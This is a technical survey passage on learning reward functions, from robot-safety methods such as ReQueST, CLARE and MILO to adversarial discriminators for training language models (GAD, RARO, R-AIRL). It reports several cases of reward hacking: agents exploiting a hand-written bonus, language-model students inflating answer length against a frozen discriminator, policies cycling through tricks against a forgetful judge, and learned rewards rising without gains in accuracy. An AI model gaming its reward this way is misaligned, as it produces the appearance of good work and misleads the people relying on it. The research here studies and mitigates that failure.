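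Later methods are also cautious but use different evidence. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) estimates uncertainty from demonstrations and produces one cautious reward at the end of training, so the robot doesn't have to plan with many rewards at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines answers to queries from several environments and penalizes states whose possible rewards differ widely. Using several environments can reduce both the ambiguity and the coverage gap.

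### ReQueST: asking about states before visiting them

Asking a person is the other way to deal with an uncertain reward. Singh and colleagues' robot arm asked about the highest-scoring states it had reached, but by then any harm has happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the user judge behaviour that has never taken place. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

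1. Record varied behaviour in the environment and train a model that predicts what each action leads to.
2. Use this model to generate imaginary runs that would be useful to ask about.
3. Show the runs to the user, who labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain a group of classifiers on the labels, and compute the reward from their average prediction.
5. Repeat until the user is satisfied, then let the robot plan with the learned reward.

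Step 2 searches for four kinds of run: those the classifiers disagree on most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like any labelled before. High-reward runs expose reward hacking, as the questions in the robot arm example did. Low-reward runs add examples of danger that are rare in ordinary behaviour.

ReQueST has the user label steps directly, so it can also settle questions that demonstrations leave open. In the three-state example, the user could label the return from A as good and pressing a as neutral.

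Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the learned reward detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Rewards learned by earlier methods detected none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The agents started from new positions in the tests, but the environment worked the same way, so the change was milder than disabling the ant's legs.

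ReQueST uses its model of the environment to generate imaginary runs, maximising each run's usefulness plus λ times the logarithm of its probability under the model. If λ is zero, the user may see incomprehensible images, but if it is large, the runs stay close to ordinary behaviour and miss the interesting cases. A model trained on data without lava probably can't produce a realistic picture of it, so ReQueST is better at filling gaps between known states than at producing something entirely new.

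Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. Using only camera images, the agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model. Feedback for the reward took another 10 hours, in which a contractor drew curves showing how good each moment of a video was. The first round of feedback used random imaginary runs, and the second used 200 runs chosen for very high or very low predicted reward.

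ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and its agent collected two of the three apples on average. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own. Removing every run with a fall from the model's data did not significantly change the agent's safety. The people rating the videos had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to stay away without any example of a fall. The comparison somewhat favored ReQueST, because the ordinary learner lost only 1 point per fall. Penalties of 5 and 10 had stopped it from learning.

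The learned reward rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best behaviour would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues also added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. A policy could in principle earn the same bonus by approaching an apple and quickly looking away.

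An agent that searches harder is more likely to find such errors. This agent compared 128 random plans, carried out the first half of the best one and then planned again. The search for informative runs was stronger because it used the gradient of the predicted reward to improve the actions directly. It is a sensible safeguard to search harder for errors before deployment than the agent will afterwards. But the low number of falls was measured with this weak planner, and a policy trained for millions of steps on the same frozen reward would search it much more thoroughly.

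## Learning a reward from stored data alone

ReQueST could still collect human feedback on imagined behaviour, but offline inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the environment during training. The recordings usually include a few expert demonstrations and a larger collection of worse behaviour. This approach suits hospitals and roads, where practice could hurt people, but it removes the correction that co-trained rewards rely on, so errors persist in situations the recordings don't cover.

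A reward fitted to data from a small part of the environment is inaccurate elsewhere and misguides the policy there. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this reward extrapolation error in *CLARE*.

### Practising inside a learned model

Many offline methods train the policy in a dynamics model, a network that learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Like the learned reward, this model can be wrong about states and actions the recordings don't cover. Suppose no recording shows the cleaning robot opening the cellar door, and the model wrongly predicts that this door leads to the kitchen. Even with a perfect reward, the policy then learns to open the door, because doing so in the model earns the kitchen's reward.

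Later defences follow the pattern of two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL. Both estimate how uncertain the model is about each state–action pair, u(s, a). MOPO trains the policy on the reward r − λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL moves the policy into an absorbing state with a low reward when u is large. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, both methods guarantee that the policy's performance in the altered model is a lower bound on its real performance, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error.

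MOPO and MOReL start from a known reward. CLARE and MILO apply the same caution when the reward must also be learned.

### How CLARE builds its reward

CLARE works as follows:

1. Train seven networks on all the recordings to predict the next state, and keep the five that do best on held-back data. Such a group is called an ensemble. Each network outputs a normal distribution, with a best guess and a spread.
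2. For each recorded pair, take the largest spread that any of the five predicts. This is the uncertainty c(s, a).
3. Compare c with a threshold u, which the user chooses, and give the pair a weight β(s, a).
4. Let the policy practise in the model, in runs of five steps that start from recorded states.
5. Update the reward on the recordings and the imagined runs, then return to step 4.

Step 5 minimises the loss

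L(r) = Z·E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β·r] + Z·E[r²],

where E stands for an average over the imagined runs, the expert data or all the recordings, and Z is 1 plus the average β. The loss falls when the reward goes down on imagined runs and up on expert data and positively weighted recordings. The last term keeps rewards from growing without limit. This is close to the GAIL loop, with imagined behaviour as the negatives.

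A pair that occurs only in imagined runs therefore gets a negative reward. Once the policy opens the cellar door in an imagined run, that action becomes a negative example. But the model never generates the cellar behind the door, so the cellar's reward stays arbitrary.

The weights depend on how well the model knows each recorded pair:

- β = N″D/(N′D_E) if c ≤ u;
- β = −D/D_E if c > u and the pair comes from the expert;
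- β = 0 otherwise.

D is the number of recorded pairs, and D_E is the number from the expert. N′ counts all pairs at or below the threshold, and N″ counts the expert pairs above it. The negative weight exactly cancels an expert pair's ordinary contribution to the loss. The positive weight spreads the cancelled amount over all the pairs at or below the threshold, which are the ones the model has learned well.

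Suppose a data set has 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 random pairs, and 1,000 of the expert pairs and 2,000 of the random pairs lie above the threshold. The last column sets an ordinary expert pair's weight to 1.

| Recorded pair | Number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, model confident | 4,000 | 1.14 |
| Expert, model unsure | 1,000 | 0 |
| Random, model confident | 3,000 | 0.14 |
| Random, model unsure | 2,000 | 0 |

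CLARE favours a random action with a predictable outcome over an expert action with an uncertain one. This keeps the policy in regions where the model is accurate, but it could also discard an expert's rare emergency manoeuvre, because the model was trained on few examples of it.

A smaller u removes more expert pairs and makes CLARE more conservative. If no expert pair exceeds u, every β is zero and no pair gets special treatment.

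### What the bound guarantees

Yue and colleagues justify these weights with a bound on the return gap, the difference between the expert's true return J(π_E) and the policy's J(π):

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ C·E_model[D(T, T̂)] + 2D(ρ̂_π, ρ̃_E) + 2D(ρ̃_E, ρ_E), with C = 2γ/(1 − γ).

D is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The first term measures how far the model's predictions T̂ are from the real outcomes T, averaged over the policy's imagined behaviour. The second compares that imagined behaviour, ρ̂_π, with the recorded demonstrations, ρ̃_E. The third compares the demonstrations with everything the expert would do, ρ_E, and only more expert data can shrink it.

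The weights follow from a trade-off between the first two terms. Moving a small share m of the policy's time away from an expert pair adds at most 2m to the second term and reduces the first by C times m times the difference in model error. Leaving the expert's path therefore lowers the sum of the two terms when C times that difference exceeds 2.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, C is 198, so a difference in model error of about 1 percentage point is enough. A C this large also makes the bound loose. Returns here are averages per step, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. Once the average model error is just over 1 per cent, the bound allows a gap of 2 and so rules nothing out.

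Even a tight bound on an average would do little to rule out rare harm. A policy that earns the maximum reward except on one disastrous step in every 200 loses only 0.01 on average.

### CLARE's results

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline learning, with seven random seeds. They compared it with behavioural cloning and with IQ-Learn, which uses no dynamics model and learns the reward and policy together through one value function. They also built MOMAX, which combines ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with an existing offline algorithm. That algorithm estimates future reward conservatively, but nothing in MOMAX makes the learned reward itself conservative.

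| Recordings | Robot | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 expert, 5,000 random | Walker2d | 2,873.8 | 256.9 | 17.8 | −525.4 |
| 5,000 expert, 5,000 medium | Walker2d | 3,613.4 | 1,676.8 | 1,674.2 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 expert | Walker2d | 4,990.5 | 2,445.4 | 1,665.7 | 23.2 |
| 10,000 expert | Hopper | 2,604.5 | 2,854.4 | 1,436.1 | 34.5 |

CLARE had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and data, and IQ-Learn had the highest in the other, Hopper with expert data only. MOMAX is a weak comparison because it scored close to zero even with 10,000 expert pairs. A more informative test removed only the weights from CLARE, and this lowered its performance.

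The random recordings contributed little. With 5,000 expert pairs alone, CLARE scored 2,858 on Walker2d, almost the same as with the random data. On Half-Cheetah, adding random data reduced the score from 1,714 to 1,114. CLARE's lead in the first row therefore comes from tolerating bad data, with no sign that it learned much from that data. Medium-quality recordings did help on all four robots.

Evidence on the threshold u is mixed. In one experiment with expert data, scores rose as u fell from 1.0 towards 0.1. But when Yue and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in all 12 combinations, 0.6 gave the best score nine times, 0.4 three times and 0.8 never. On Walker2d with random data, the score was 2,990 with 0.6 and 1,083 with 0.8. Yue and colleagues reported the best value for each task, which means choosing u by running the finished policies. An engineer who can't test in the real environment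 can't choose it that way.

Yue and colleagues also froze the learned reward and used it to train a policy in the actual simulator. The policy learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward. The frozen AMP discriminator failed a similar test. Yue and colleagues attribute their reward's success to its conservatism, although they did not test a frozen reward without it.

These scores are returns for simulated locomotion, so they don't measure safety. CLARE calls its policy training step "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means staying near the data. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) instead names the precision of the inferred reward as the key measure.

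### MILO: a penalty outside the discriminator

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, keep the adversarial cost separate from the penalty for uncertainty. Their method, MILO, trains a discriminator f that assigns high cost to the policy's imagined behaviour and low cost to the expert's. The policy then minimises f + b, where b(s, a) is the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions. MILO computes b for every state-action pair in the imagined behaviour, whereas CLARE computes its uncertainty only for recorded pairs.

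In the theoretical version, f lies between 0 and 1 and b can reach 2H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The penalty for a single step into a completely unknown region can therefore exceed the largest total penalty the discriminator could give over the whole episode. The discriminator's value there hardly matters, just as a learned driving reward hardly matters when the collision penalty is large enough.

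This leads to a more useful bound than CLARE's, because MILO's return gap depends on the model's uncertainty along the *expert's* path, not the learned policy's. The penalty makes every policy look no better than it really is, and the expert's policy is one of the candidates. The learner can therefore do much worse than the expert only if the model is uncertain along the expert's path or there are too few demonstrations. The recordings don't have to cover the rest of the environment.

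Chang and colleagues tested this with very few expert pairs and a million recorded steps from a mediocre policy. Removing the penalty generally made the results worse. They then switched to recordings from weaker policies, which were less likely to cover the expert's path. The table gives the score as a percentage of the expert's, over five seeds.

| Robot | Original recordings | Weaker policy | Random policy |
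|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95 | 66 | 42 |
| Walker2d | 72 | 27 | 23 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant | 102 | 99 | 21 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 72 | 8 |

Pessimism was not enough to produce a good policy once the recordings no longer covered good behaviour. The policy achieved almost nothing on HalfCheetah, but on Ant the weaker recordings were still good enough to learn from.

Recent methods apply the caution elsewhere. *SR-Reward* (2025) lowers the learned reward at artificial points near the demonstrations. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) lowers the estimated future value of unfamiliar actions without changing the reward.

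### An unfamiliar state may be a good one

All these penalties share a drawback with inverse reward design: they measure how little the learner knows about a state, not how bad the state is. MURAL's optimistic classifier assigns an unexplored shortcut and an unexplored staircase the same even chance of success, and a pessimistic reward steers the learner away from both.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two slot machines. The stored data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on this data has about ten times as much uncertainty for the second machine. If the penalty on uncertainty is large enough, the learner plays the first machine forever, even if the second nearly always pays out.

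Their alternative treats each ensemble member as a possible world and trains the policy to do well on average across them. After deployment, this policy tries the second machine a few times and then settles on the better one. A scaled-up version, tested on 33 sets of recordings with known rewards, roughly matched the leading conservative algorithms overall and beat the best previous results on seven sets. Among the realistic tasks, it did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. But the method relies on experimenting in the real world, which could be disastrous in settings riskier than a slot machine, such as a staircase.

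Defenders of pessimism can reply that the loss is limited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the recordings cover well. The learner misses the unknown shortcut, but it should find the best of the well-covered routes. This is usually enough for imitation, since the target is the expert's route.

Scoring each option by the lowest reward consistent with the data fails when every option is unfamiliar. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case with two candidate answers, one good and one bad, where this method scores both 0, so the learner can't choose between them. Caution during offline training may also do harm later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that it increased reward hacking in reasoning models once they began training online.

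### Evidence about harm

A learner can tell dangerous states from merely new ones only if it has some evidence about danger. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 supply this evidence, some by counting safety violations directly.

The simplest way to learn what to penalise is from examples of bad behaviour. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) learn a safe policy offline from recordings that people have marked as non-preferred. OSIL's learned cost estimates how likely behaviour is to be non-preferred, so novelty alone no longer leads to a penalty.

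*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe. One classifier learns to tell the safe set from a large unlabelled collection, and a second does the same for the fast set. DexDICE accepts a state–action pair as safe if the first classifier scores it above a threshold that nearly all the safe demonstrations pass. The policy then imitates the fast expert as closely as it can using only accepted pairs. It can use a safe action much more often than the cautious expert did.

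They tested this on 38 simulated tasks with hidden safety costs, giving each method ten demonstrations of each kind and running it with five seeds. DemoDICE-S, a competing method, pulls the policy towards the safe expert's overall behaviour.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast expert | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 |
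| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

DexDICE was about as safe as DemoDICE-S and considerably better at the tasks. It still exceeded the limit on seven of them.

On a real wheeled robot, it reached the goal in all ten trials and never came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle. A policy cloned from the safe demonstrations reached the goal eight times, took twice as long and spent 3.8 per cent of its time within that distance. Ten successes in ten trials are encouraging, but a robot that fails one trial in four would still succeed in all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

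Seo and colleagues also prove that an ideal version has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the classifier's error is small for every state–action pair, which training can't ensure where there are no recordings. It also assumes a policy confined to the accepted region, whereas the real policy gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this second gap. Moving each proposed action back into the accepted region reduced the gap and modestly lowered the return, but some states may have no acceptable action.

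Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer danger from what the expert avoids. Suppose an expert robot always walks around an empty patch of floor, although crossing it would be quicker. If the robot is as good as possible at the task, the patch must be off limits. Their method, CF-KKT, slightly changes the expert's actions inside a learned model. It labels the resulting imagined run unsafe if the known reward goes up, but not merely because the run looks unfamiliar.

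The experiments counted the steps that broke a hidden rule in 1,000-step episodes, over ten seeds. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns constraints offline. Unlike CF-KKT, ICSDICE and IQ-Learn also had recordings of worse behaviour to train on.

| Task | | ICSDICE | IQ-Learn | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Return | 1,257 | 65 | 1,130 |
| | Violations | 87.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Blocked Ant | Return | 2,265 | 258 | 2,449 |
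| | Violations | 82.3 | 145.3 | 15.3 |
| Blocked Hopper | Return | 420 | 269 | 454 |
| | Violations | 110.6 | 134.1 | 17.6 |

On the first task, ICSDICE had the highest return and the most violations. IQ-Learn hardly moved forward on that task and had few violations, but on the second task it had a poor return and the most violations. Returns alone would have been a bad guide to safety on either task.

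CF-KKT's inference depends on the expert being optimal and the reward being known. If the expert overlooked a harmless shortcut, CF-KKT will label it unsafe. Its model also learns only from expert data, so a predicted improvement may be a model error.

### When ensemble members agree and are wrong

An ensemble's disagreement does not reveal errors that all its members share. Khan and Šiljak (2026) show this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with three models that use features from camera images to predict how a simulated pusher will move a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew 2.79-fold, while disagreement fell to 0.77 of its usual level. Used as an alarm, disagreement flagged 2 per cent of the slippery runs, below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change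 in friction did.

The researchers traced the failure to the models' inputs. All three models received the pusher's velocity as a number but did not use the block's response to earlier pushes, which was the only sign of the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble of the same design would not help.

Disagreement was more useful in other tests, within limits. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for behaviour like the task policy's. For random behaviour it was 0.027, too close to zero to be conclusive. The estimate was least informative away from familiar behaviour, where a conservative method needs it most. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement in a robot model identified the runs that were going wrong, with a correlation of at least 0.58 at any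 fixed number of steps ahead, but the size of the disagreement did not match the size of the error. That is enough to rank runs, but the guarantees for MOPO and MOReL require an uncertainty estimate at least as large as the true error.

MILO is more exposed to this problem than CLARE. If its ensemble members agree about an imagined cellar door, b is close to zero and only the discriminator can discourage the policy from using it. CLARE lowers the reward on imagined runs whether or not the members agree, and uses their uncertainty only to weight the recordings. CLARE's policy can still fail if the model is wrong about familiar-looking states, as on the slippery floor.

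Khan and Šiljak's experiment also suggests a partial remedy. The gap between the predicted and the observed next state doubled on the slippery floor, even though disagreement fell. A deployed robot could monitor this gap and slow down or ask for help when it grows. Because the robot can measure the gap only after taking a step, the warning can keep it from continuing across a slippery floor but not from taking the first step onto a staircase.

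## Discriminators that train language models

A language model can generate new answers to stored questions without endangering anyone, so its developers can keep training the discriminator on new behaviour, which the offline methods could not do.

Developers use such discriminators mostly for distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to answer like a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher is a commercial product, they usually see only its text, not the probabilities it assigned to other words. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning for text. It has the same weakness as other cloning, because the student learns to continue the teacher's sentences but has to continue its own when it is used. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed Generative Adversarial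 Distillation (GAD), which trains the student on its own answers.

### The adversarial loop for text

GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with a new final layer. It reads a question and an answer and outputs one number, the score s. After a warm-up in which the student imitates the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart, GAD repeats four steps:

1. Take a question and the teacher's stored answer, y_T, and have the student write eight answers of its own.
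2. Give each student answer y_S its score s(y_S) as the reward.
3. Adjust the student so that its higher-scoring answers become more likely.
4. Adjust the discriminator to lower the pairwise loss −log σ(s(y_T) − s(y_S)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when the student's does. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score is again the logarithm of the density ratio, plus a constant that can differ from question to question. Their proof assumes that both models give every possible answer a nonzero probability, as language models do. The ideal score therefore exists even for absurd answers, but no realistic number of samples would reveal it.

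Step 3 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one question with each other. Each answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages it, is

A = (s − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 5.02, 5.01, 5.01 and 5.00 give the same advantages. Adding a constant to every reward, which reduced collisions in the driving simulations, would therefore not change the advantages here. If the student matched the teacher perfectly, the ideal scores would all be equal, but a real discriminator's scores would still differ slightly by chance. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those chance differences would produce advantages as large as those from real differences between answers.

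The questions always come from the data set, so during training the region without data consists of new answers to those questions. A language model can write any sequence of words, whereas a robot can reach only the states that physics allows. Almost the only limits on the language model are the restricted size of each update and a penalty for drifting from its starting point, which has a weight of only 0.001 in GAD.

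### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues tested what happens without step 4. They fine-tuned a student for one pass through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator for two passes to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student began reward hacking. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. They report that training was stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of hacking, when the discriminator was trained alongside the student. Their standard runs had about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.

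The reason for the growth is uncertain because the scores of the long answers were not published. The discriminator may have learned a small, real difference and extrapolated it too far, as in the running robot example. Qwen students trained only by imitation wrote answers 9 to 11 tokens shorter than the teacher's on average. A discriminator that learned to give slightly longer answers higher scores could keep raising the score as answers grew far beyond any length in its data.

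The frozen discriminator had also been trained against only one version of the student. One frozen at the end of co-training would have been trained on many more kinds of failure and might have kept working for longer, although AMP's discriminator had that advantage and still failed with a new policy.

For the main experiments, Chi and colleagues collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained five student models from the open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored each student's answers against reference answers that GPT-4o had written, with 50 meaning equal quality. The table shows results on 500 held-out prompts, on which the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

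| Student | Score before | Imitation only | GAD | Tokens before | Tokens with GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

GAD had the best score for every student, and human raters preferred its answers in most comparisons. But the last column casts some doubt on the claim that there was no hacking. Chi and colleagues write that GAD preserves the original model's answer lengths. That is roughly true on one of the other test sets, but here the answers became 11 to 36 per cent longer, and all five students wrote more than the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, which may have favoured longer answers. Chi and colleagues also chose each student's highest-scoring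 version of acceptable length, so the table would not show a run that became too wordy later. Co-training clearly prevented the runaway growth in length, but it may have left a milder drift towards longer answers.

Scores also drop if the discriminator becomes too good too early. Without the student's warm-up, the 7B model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could easily tell the two sources apart. Giving the 3B student a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

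### What a co-trained discriminator forgets

Step 4 uses only the student's latest answers as negatives. Ma and colleagues describe a question with three kinds of answer: a correct one, an invented one and an unhelpful refusal. If the student switches from inventing answers to refusing, the invented answers disappear from the discriminator's training data. The teacher never gave them either, so nothing keeps their scores low. The student can still produce them, and will be rewarded for it if their scores have drifted upwards. This is like the bathroom in the four-room example turning back into a cellar once the robot stopped going there.

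Their remedy is to keep the last 4,096 comparisons, each containing a question, the teacher's answer and an old student answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from fresh answers. The discriminator gets the same total amount of training as before, and the student still learns only from its fresh answers.

Losses are never negative, so the average loss on the whole batch is at least half the average loss on the stored comparisons. If a discriminator's average loss on the batch is 0.1, its average loss on the stored comparisons is at most 0.2, so it can't have forgotten many of those failures.

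Old negatives also make the score less sensitive to sudden changes in the student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise, and the student has just gone from giving A 50 per cent of the time to 20 per cent. With fresh negatives, A ideally scores 2.77 points more than B. With half the negatives from the older student, the gap is 2.01. GRPO would cancel this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap when there are only two distinct scores. Old negatives therefore affect the student only where they change the order of the scores or, with at least three kinds of answer, their relative spacing.

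Ma and colleagues compared their method with GAD on two student models, with three pairs of training runs for each. Three other language models scored the answers on four sets of prompts. The table gives the average scores.

| Scored by | Qwen2.5 7B, GAD | Qwen2.5 7B, old negatives | Llama 3.1 8B, GAD | Llama 3.1 8B, old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
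| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains are small (1.0 to 2.0 points) but consistent, since the new method scored higher on every set of prompts with every scoring model. For the Qwen student, GAD scored only 0.5 and 0.1 points above plain imitation with the first two scoring models, so the old negatives contributed more than the adversarial loop had on its own.

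For one run of each method, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer just before each of 748 updates. A rate below 50 per cent means that it preferred the student's answers more often, as it would if the student had just found a weakness in the reward. The rate fell below 50 per cent six times for GAD, with a low of 41 per cent, and once for the version with old negatives, at 46 per cent. With only one run of each, the difference could partly be luck. Both discriminators preferred the teacher's answer about 90 per cent of the time on average, so neither student was close to indistinguishable from the teacher, however similar their quality scores.

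The pool holds only answers that the student wrote in about the last 16 training steps, so a failure that the student stopped producing 20 steps ago is no longer in it. The pool also gives the discriminator no information about answers that the student has never produced. Ma and colleagues did not count how often old failures returned.

### RARO: a discriminator that reasons first

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a much longer memory. Its method, RARO, teaches a model to reason from expert answers that don't include any reasoning. A single language model serves as both policy and discriminator. The policy reasons in writing and then answers. The discriminator reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons in writing, and then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

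The policy and the discriminator both learn by reinforcement learning. The policy earns 1 if the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. On the mathematical tasks, the discriminator earns 1 for naming the expert correctly and 0.55 for a tie. A discriminator that is 52 per cent sure would earn 0.52 on average by naming an answer, so it does better to declare a tie. Without this option, a discriminator facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. In training, the discriminator declared a tie in about 70 per cent of cases.

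Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with three tasks: Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems; and writing poems from a prompt. GPT-5 compared the poems with published ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, of comparisons won.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
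|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

Half of the discriminator's comparisons come from a store of all the policy's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the policy learned to cycle through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator had forgotten it. After about 300 steps the discriminator's reward swung widely, and eventually it rated every comparison a tie, which left the policy nothing to learn from. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning alone. This is the most direct evidence that forgetting does harm, because the policy exploited it repeatedly within a single run.

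The store did not stabilise training on poetry. The rewards for both roles and the quality of the poems kept oscillating, although the quality improved overall. Cai and colleagues note that the discriminator may reward very different answers at different points in training, and they leave open how much of the oscillation reflects real differences of taste.

They also used the trained discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament. Every match compared two policy answers, whereas every training pair had included one from the expert. The tournament still raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 58 to 68 per cent. For poetry, the same model won 25 per cent of its comparisons with or without the tournament. The discriminator had evidently learned something about correct mathematics that also applied to pairs of policy answers, but much less about what makes one of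 the model's own poems better than another.

### Style instead of substance

Telling two writers apart doesn't require knowing which of them is right. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discriminator trained in the usual way learned mostly style. Their method, R-AIRL, uses the logit as a reward for written reasoning, like AIRL, but changes the labels:

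- **Positives** are the expert's reasoning and any student reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer.
- **Negatives** are student reasoning that reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

Each class now contains both writing styles, so style no longer separates them. With the usual labels, a 3B Qwen model solved 31 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When the labels depended on the final answer, it solved 56 per cent, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. With all the deliberate errors added, that correlation reached 0.54, and the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

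The deliberate errors provide negative examples in places that the expert and the student may never reach. They hardly changed the trained student's accuracy, but they made the reward better at choosing among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers gained 8 percentage points without the deliberate errors and up to 18 with them.

Fanconi and colleagues present R-AIRL as needing no external checker. This is slightly overstated for mathematics, because comparing a final answer with the expert's is almost the same as checking it.

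They also varied how many tokens the discriminator scored. The table shows the percentage of questions a 7B Qwen model answered correctly on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Training method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| R-AIRL, last token scored | 85.8 | 48.5 |
| R-AIRL, every 15th token scored | 78.8 | 50.6 |
| R-AIRL, every token scored | 38.4 | 43.8 |

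Scoring every token worked very badly for this model on GSM8K, though not for every model Fanconi and colleagues tried. They attribute the failure to errors in the individual token scores, which add noise to the reward. They also found reward hacking in some runs, more often with dense scoring: the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. Limiting the size of the rewards made no consistent difference.

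The reward behind the 38.4 per cent still contained useful information. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers from the same student raised accuracy to 55.7 per cent. Choosing among 16 finished answers is much less likely to find the reward's errors than training on it for hundreds of steps.

The reward for each token could also locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in correct solutions. The sharpest drop in reward came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. But the planted errors were the same kinds as those in the discriminator's training data, so the test can't show whether the discriminator would detect unfamiliar ones.

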